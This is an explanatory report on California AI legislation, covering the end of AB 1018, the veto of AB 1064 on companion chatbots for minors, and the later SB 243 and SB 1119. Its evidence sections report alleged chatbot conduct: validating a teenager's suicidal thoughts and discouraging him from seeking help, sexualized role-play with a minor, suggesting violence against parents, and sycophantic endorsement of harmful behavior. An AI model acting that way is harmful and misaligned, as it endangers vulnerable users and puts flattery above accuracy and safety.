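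The staff also expected the bill to cost the Judicial Council hundreds of millions of dollars a year. For AB 2930, which also covered criminal justice, the council had estimated less than $15 million. The staff explained the new figure by saying that universities, nonprofits and the state of Virginia, which supply courts with tools for assessing defendants before trial, would probably not do the work needed to comply, so courts would lose the tools. The worry was reasonable because the suppliers earn little from this software, but it made the estimate depend on a guess about how they would behave. In its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), the Judicial Council of California shared the goal of keeping people from handing their decisions over to software, but opposed the bill unless Bauer-Kahan amended it.

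Other agencies were unsure whether the bill applied to them. The corrections department reported that it used no automated decision systems, but listed the risk-scoring program COMPAS among the tools that might count. These figures are all for the 2025 versions of the bill. The 2026 amendments dropped criminal justice and the duty to test, which should have eliminated much of the courts' cost.

### The pause, the revival and the end

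On September 12, 2025, hours before that year's session ended, Bauer-Kahan announced that she would hold AB 1018 until 2026. She wanted more time to talk with the governor's office and other interested parties, according to the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025). She said the pause was "not a retreat from our responsibility to protect Californians". CalMatters (2025) reported that the talks would include the bill's opponents. Senator Scott Wiener had the bill moved to the inactive file the next day.

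It stayed there for more than eleven months. According to FastDemocracy, a legislative tracking site, the Senate took the bill off the inactive file and amended it on August 21, 2026, ten days before the session ended. California's constitution generally requires a bill to be public in its final form for 72 hours before a vote, so the August 28 amendments left only August 31, the last day of the session, for a Senate vote. The Assembly would also have had to approve the Senate's changes by midnight that day.

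The bill became eligible for a Senate floor vote on August 30, its last recorded step, but the Senate never held one. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan, D-San Ramon)* lists the bill as dead because it missed the deadline.

Neither Bauer-Kahan nor the sponsors appear to have explained publicly why the Senate did not take up the bill. The late schedule may be the whole reason, but it could also be the result of something else, such as too few votes or an expected veto. The legislative history does not show which.

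### What California law covers without it

Workers did get some new protection in 2026. Newsom signed SB 947, Senator McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act", in the second half of September. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported it as one of several laws on AI at work. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 947*, 2026).

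SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone. Tobey and colleagues wrote that no other state has such a ban. If an employer relies primarily on a system, a person must corroborate its output. The employer must then notify the worker that it used the system and, on request, describe the worker's data behind the decision. Employers also may not use software to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it. Newsom signed a separate bill on workplace surveillance, AB 1883 (Alajaji, 2026, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*). SB 947's rules on discipline and firing do not help job applicants, whom AB 1018 would have covered.

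Applicants have some protection under the Civil Rights Council's employment rules, which took effect in October 2025. The rules make clear that an employer can violate discrimination law by using biased software, and they require employers to keep related records for four years. Whether an employer tested for bias can count as evidence in a discrimination case. The rules do not give every rejected applicant an explanation or an appeal.

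The privacy agency's rules are broader, covering housing, lending, education and health care as well as work. From January 2027, businesses subject to the state's privacy law must tell people before using automated technology for a significant decision and explain its use on request. They must also let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. But the rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, which is close to the limit the Chamber of Commerce wanted for AB 1018. They also exclude government agencies and many small businesses.

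The rejected tenant's rights could therefore vary greatly with her landlord. If a large company rejected her automatically, the privacy agency's rules would probably apply. If a small landlord did so, she would have to rely mainly on federal credit reporting law. That law entitles her to know that a screening report counted against her and to dispute the mistaken eviction with the company that compiled the report, but it does not require the landlord to reconsider her application.

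## What did AB 1064 demand of chatbots for minors, and what followed its veto?

In the same month as AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, sponsored by Common Sense Media. Over seven months she narrowed it from regulating many AI products used by children to a single rule about companion chatbots. Newsom still vetoed it on October 13, 2025. Eleven months later he signed SB 1119, which covers much of the same chatbot behavior but requires companies to take reasonable precautions rather than ensure a safe result.

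### How the bill shrank

The April 2025 version of AB 1064 followed the approach of the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and bans the riskiest. A new nine-member state board would have set the criteria for four risk levels, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). Developers would have had to keep minors away from products at the highest level, which included companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt to provide therapy, manipulate a child into harmful behavior or cause a harmful emotional attachment.

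The list also included software that collected children's biometric data, assessed their emotions outside medical care, or scraped pictures of their faces from the internet, with some exceptions for parental consent. It covered social scoring too, such as a school rejecting a girl from a program because software had rated her behavior on a gaming site. Less dangerous products, such as software that grades pupils, would have needed assessments before and after release. The bill would also have required independent audits, consumer labels and a public registry.

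By late May Bauer-Kahan had removed the board, the risk levels and the audits. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) describes a simpler bill that directly prohibited making the most dangerous products for children. By September only the chatbot rule remained. Supporters said the bill was narrowed because of the state's budget problems, while Assembly staff wrote in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) that the deleted provisions had "raised opposition concerns". The narrower bill passed the Senate 31–6 and the Assembly 60–8.

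### The final rule

Under the final text, which AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) reproduces, an operator could not have offered a companion chatbot to a Californian under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of these:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a licensed or credentialed professional directly supervising it, or discouraging the child from getting help from a professional or a suitable adult
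- encouraging the child to hurt others or break the law, including by creating child sexual abuse material
- having erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child
- putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of accuracy or the child's safety
- optimizing for engagement at the expense of the safeguards against the other five

The bill defined a companion chatbot as a generative AI system that simulates a sustained, humanlike relationship through conversation. To qualify, a system had to remember past interactions and preferences to personalize the conversation and keep the user engaged, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and carry on a continuing dialogue about personal matters. The definition excluded customer service bots, companies' internal tools, and systems designed and marketed solely for efficiency, research or technical help.

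Until 2027, the rule would have applied only if the operator actually knew that a user was a child. After that, it would have applied unless the operator had reasonably determined that the user was not a child. The Attorney General could have sought $25,000 per violation and a court order. A child who suffered actual harm, or a parent or guardian acting for the child, could have sued for actual and punitive damages.

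### A homework tutor and a role-play companion

A tutoring program that remembers which fractions a student got wrong and talks only about math would have fallen outside the definition because it never asks about her feelings. A friendlier tutor might ask whether she is still upset about Friday's test and bring up the quarrel at home she mentioned last week. That tutor has all three features, and the exemptions did not mention education. A general-purpose chatbot with the same features could have been covered even if the student used it only for algebra. Committee staff intended this, writing that the definition included general-purpose chatbots that simulate relationships.

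The tutor's maker would then have had to meet a demanding standard. A language model can produce almost any text, so a company can make a harmful answer rare but can hardly prove that it will never occur. Much would have depended on whether courts limited "foreseeably" to failures that competent testing would reveal or extended it to any known weakness of language models. The bill offered no defense to a company that had taken reasonable precautions. Even encouragement would have been risky, since a tutor that calls a wrong answer "nearly right" might be putting a student's feelings ahead of accuracy.

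An app that lets a fifteen-year-old talk to a fantasy prince every night is much closer to what Bauer-Kahan wanted to regulate. It would clearly have been a companion chatbot, and its operator would have had to prevent erotic scenes and encouragement of self-harm. The prince could still have been the teenager's friend, because the final text no longer mentioned harmful emotional attachment. But the rule against encouraging violence had no exception for fiction, so a character who urged the hero into battle might have caused a dispute.

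### The evidence for the bill

The bill's findings cited two deaths, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, who died by suicide in April 2025. A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him information about methods. Wolffe reports in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* that Raine's parents were among those who urged Newsom to support AB 1064.

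Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a romantic and sexualized relationship with a character on the app Character.AI. In another case, a Texas family alleged that chatbots had encouraged their autistic 17-year-old to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be justified.

These accounts come largely from the families' complaints. The Florida case has since settled, so how far the chatbot contributed to the boy's death remains unresolved. The Raine case still helps explain the bill's broad definition, because it involved ChatGPT, which is not marketed mainly as a companion and would not have been covered by a law limited to dedicated companion apps.

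Common Sense Media reported that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions by May 2025 and that over half used them regularly. About a third of users reported negative experiences. A report by Minnesota's attorney general gave lower figures, with about half of teenagers using companion chatbots and 24% using them at least weekly. Use is common by either measure, but these figures don't show how often it causes serious harm.

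More systematic evidence supports the rule on validation. Chatbots tend to flatter and agree with their users, a tendency known as sycophancy, partly because developers train them on human ratings that favor agreeable answers. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew part of an update to its GPT-4o model because the update had made the chatbot too flattering. After the veto, Cheng and colleagues, computer scientists at Stanford, found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human answers did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites their study in *Companion chatbots* (2026), its staff analysis of SB 1119.

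### The industry campaign

The main opponents were TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, trade groups whose members include many of the largest technology companies. A coalition led by CCIA argued that companies could comply only by banning everyone under 18, which would deprive students of tutors, translators and language-learning tools. It said ordinary weight-loss advice might encourage disordered eating in a user who had not disclosed an illness. It also asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who asks if Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die.

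Those examples exposed a problem with the bill's wording on accuracy. But Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, exaggerated when he wrote that it would be hard to find an AI tool outside the bill's definition, since many AI tools, such as translators and coding assistants, do not ask users about their emotions. *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, from Bauer-Kahan's office, said the bill was "not going after these learning benefits".

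Ads against AB 1064 mostly made the classroom argument. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that TechNet had spent roughly $10,000 on Facebook and Instagram ads against the bill. The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the incubator Y Combinator, had spent over $50,000 in three months on ads about California politics. More than two dozen of its ads attacked AB 1064, and dozens more attacked another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills.

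In the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying, and CCIA reported $60,000. Common Sense Media reported over $94,000. These totals cover many bills and leave out the summer, when lobbying was probably heaviest. Bauer-Kahan said no group had ever before hired new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her.

Common Sense Media called the opposition a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Newsday reported that the tech industry spent at least $2.5 million over six months lobbying on a group of AI bills. How much of that went toward defeating AB 1064 is unknown.

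### The veto and SB 243

Newsom largely accepted the industry's main argument. In his veto message, he called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent" but warned that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He argued that teenagers need to learn how AI works and recognize its biases and errors, and that the state could not prepare them by denying them the tools. He promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026.

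AB 1064 did not ban minors from using chatbots, so Newsom's prediction that it could lead to a ban depended on how companies would respond. Character.AI, which had faced several lawsuits, gave the prediction some support later that month by announcing that it would bar users under 18. OpenAI, also facing a lawsuit, had chosen parental controls instead. A company that sells role-play can give up teenage users more easily than one whose product they use for schoolwork, but the bill would have exposed both to punitive damages.

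Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed to see Governor Newsom side with Big Tech", in a statement quoted in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Her office also published her warning that AI must not become "a suicide coach" for children (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2025). Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, blamed the veto on "tremendous pressure" from the tech lobby. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (Common Sense Media, 2025), he promised to strengthen the bill that fall and try again in 2026.

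On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is not human if they might otherwise be misled, and to maintain a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm. For users known to be minors, operators must also provide a reminder every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

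Bauer-Kahan and Padilla had supported each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress came to favor Padilla's SB 243 over AB 1064, while TechNet still had concerns about both. Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before it passed, after amendments removed independent audits and weakened other protections.

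Newsom described SB 243 as preventing chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, but its rule on such material covered only sexually explicit images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct. It might not have reached the kind of written sexual role-play alleged in the Setzer case. In StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media objected more broadly that SB 243 would not stop companies from offering children the dangerous products that AB 1064 would have kept from them.

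### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots' Child Safety* (December 2025) reported that Bauer-Kahan planned to reintroduce her bill. "They've spent a lot of money, and their influence is real," she told Insurance Journal (2026) of the technology companies, but she insisted they would not deter legislators.

Her bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, first tried a ballot measure on chatbot safety, which it proposed with OpenAI early in 2026. The measure included rules on age checks, risk assessments, content, privacy and audits. A coalition of child safety and civil society groups objected both to the measure and to writing such rules outside the legislature. Children Now, a children's group, found "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. By April the partners had paused the campaign, according to *Companion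 chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 2023.

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote AB 2023 with Bauer-Kahan, and Padilla carried a parallel bill, SB 1119. Both bills built on the ballot measure's framework and dropped AB 1064's central rule. Only SB 1119, which OpenAI backed, reached the governor. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026) records a final Senate vote of 39–0 on August 31. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* names Padilla, Wicks and Bauer-Kahan as the bill's authors. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, under the name Adam's Law.

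### What SB 1119 requires

SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. That definition is at least as broad as AB 1064's and also includes general-purpose chatbots. The important change is in operators' duties. The table compares the three measures.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 243 (2025) | SB 1119 (2026) |
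|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | No chatbot for minors if it is foreseeably capable of six kinds of harm | Disclosure and a suicide protocol, with additional measures for minors | Reasonable measures against 14 behaviors, a crisis protocol and protective settings |
| Who gets a minor's protections | Known minors; from 2027, anyone not reasonably found to be an adult | Known minors | Users identified as minors, or all users if the operator does not check ages |
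| Independent audits | No | No | Yes, every two years |
| Penalties and damages | $25,000 per violation; actual and punitive damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one; actual damages |

Operators must either determine users' ages or give every user the protections required for children. To determine ages, they will rely first on a signal from the user's phone or computer. The signal comes from a separate law that lets parents enter a child's age bracket when they set up a device. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the signed text, shows no delayed start for the age requirement, so it should apply from January 1, 2027.

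Most other duties begin on July 1, 2027. An operator must then assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. If children can use the chatbot, the operator must have a crisis protocol that refers them to a suicide hotline or similar service. When the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either connect the child directly to a helpline or, unless it would endanger the child, notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's.

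By default, the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications. Sessions end after one hour, and daily use is limited to two hours. Only a parent can change these settings, though the memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and over. The limits respond to a problem described in AB 1064's findings, that safeguards become less reliable in long conversations.

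Large operators must have a first audit by January 1, 2029, or before releasing their first chatbot if that is later. Those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. California must also open its registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, so an early audit could take place before auditors have to register.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special protections for minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, but its replacements do not start until July. For those six months, the state's chatbot law may not require break reminders or measures against sexual content for minors, though the general suicide protocol stays in force.

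### What survived from AB 1064

SB 1119 covers most of the harms listed in AB 1064, including encouragement of self-harm, disordered eating and drug use, amateur therapy, and sexual content. It replaces the rule on validation with one on "excessive praise or flattery", which avoids the Santa problem. SB 1119 also adds some restrictions. Chatbots may not express romantic interest in children, encourage them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or claim to be conscious. Operators may not sell children's personal information or use what children reveal in conversation to target ads at them, except for ads based on interests expressed in the current session.

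Under SB 1119, a chatbot playing a fantasy prince could no longer court a fifteen-year-old, but it could still act as a friend. A math tutor chatbot that sometimes gave a harmful answer could stay on the market if its maker took reasonable measures. The main protection from AB 1064 that SB 1119 dropped was the ban on offering children chatbots foreseeably capable of harm. A family whose child is harmed will generally have to show that the company's precautions were inadequate and, for emotional harm, that the child suffered serious distress. SB 1119 also left out the broader rules on biometric data, social scores and emotion recognition.

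### Critics of the new law

Some advocates wanted SB 1119 to be closer to AB 1064. In July the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and the group Parent Collective asked for elements of a recently passed New York chatbot bill that built on AB 1064's language. CFT, a teachers' union, wanted a clear ban on simulating friendship or affection with children, but the final text prohibited only simulated romance.

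Later amendments also weakened oversight. The July version would have required operators to alert a linked parent within 12 hours of finding a substantial risk of any covered harm. It would also have given the Attorney General every full audit report. Under the final law, the Attorney General receives a summary and can obtain the full report only for cause. The public will see a shorter summary on the company's website.

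Businesses had the opposite complaints. TechNet argued that the state had no evidence yet on whether SB 243 was working, and that a two-hour limit made little sense for a 17-year-old using a general-purpose assistant for schoolwork. The limit stayed, although parents can change it. The American Innovators Network objected to the cost for startups, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the penalties excessive. The revenue exemption and the removal of punitive damages addressed much of that criticism.

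The network also argued that the July version's ban on "excessively sycophantic" responses was vague and might violate the First Amendment. The final wording is more specific, but someone must still judge how much praise is too much. Committee staff argued that the government can restrict the output of an AI system operating on its own, and noted that the judge in the Setzer case had rejected Character.AI's free speech defense. They acknowledged that courts were only beginning to consider the question.
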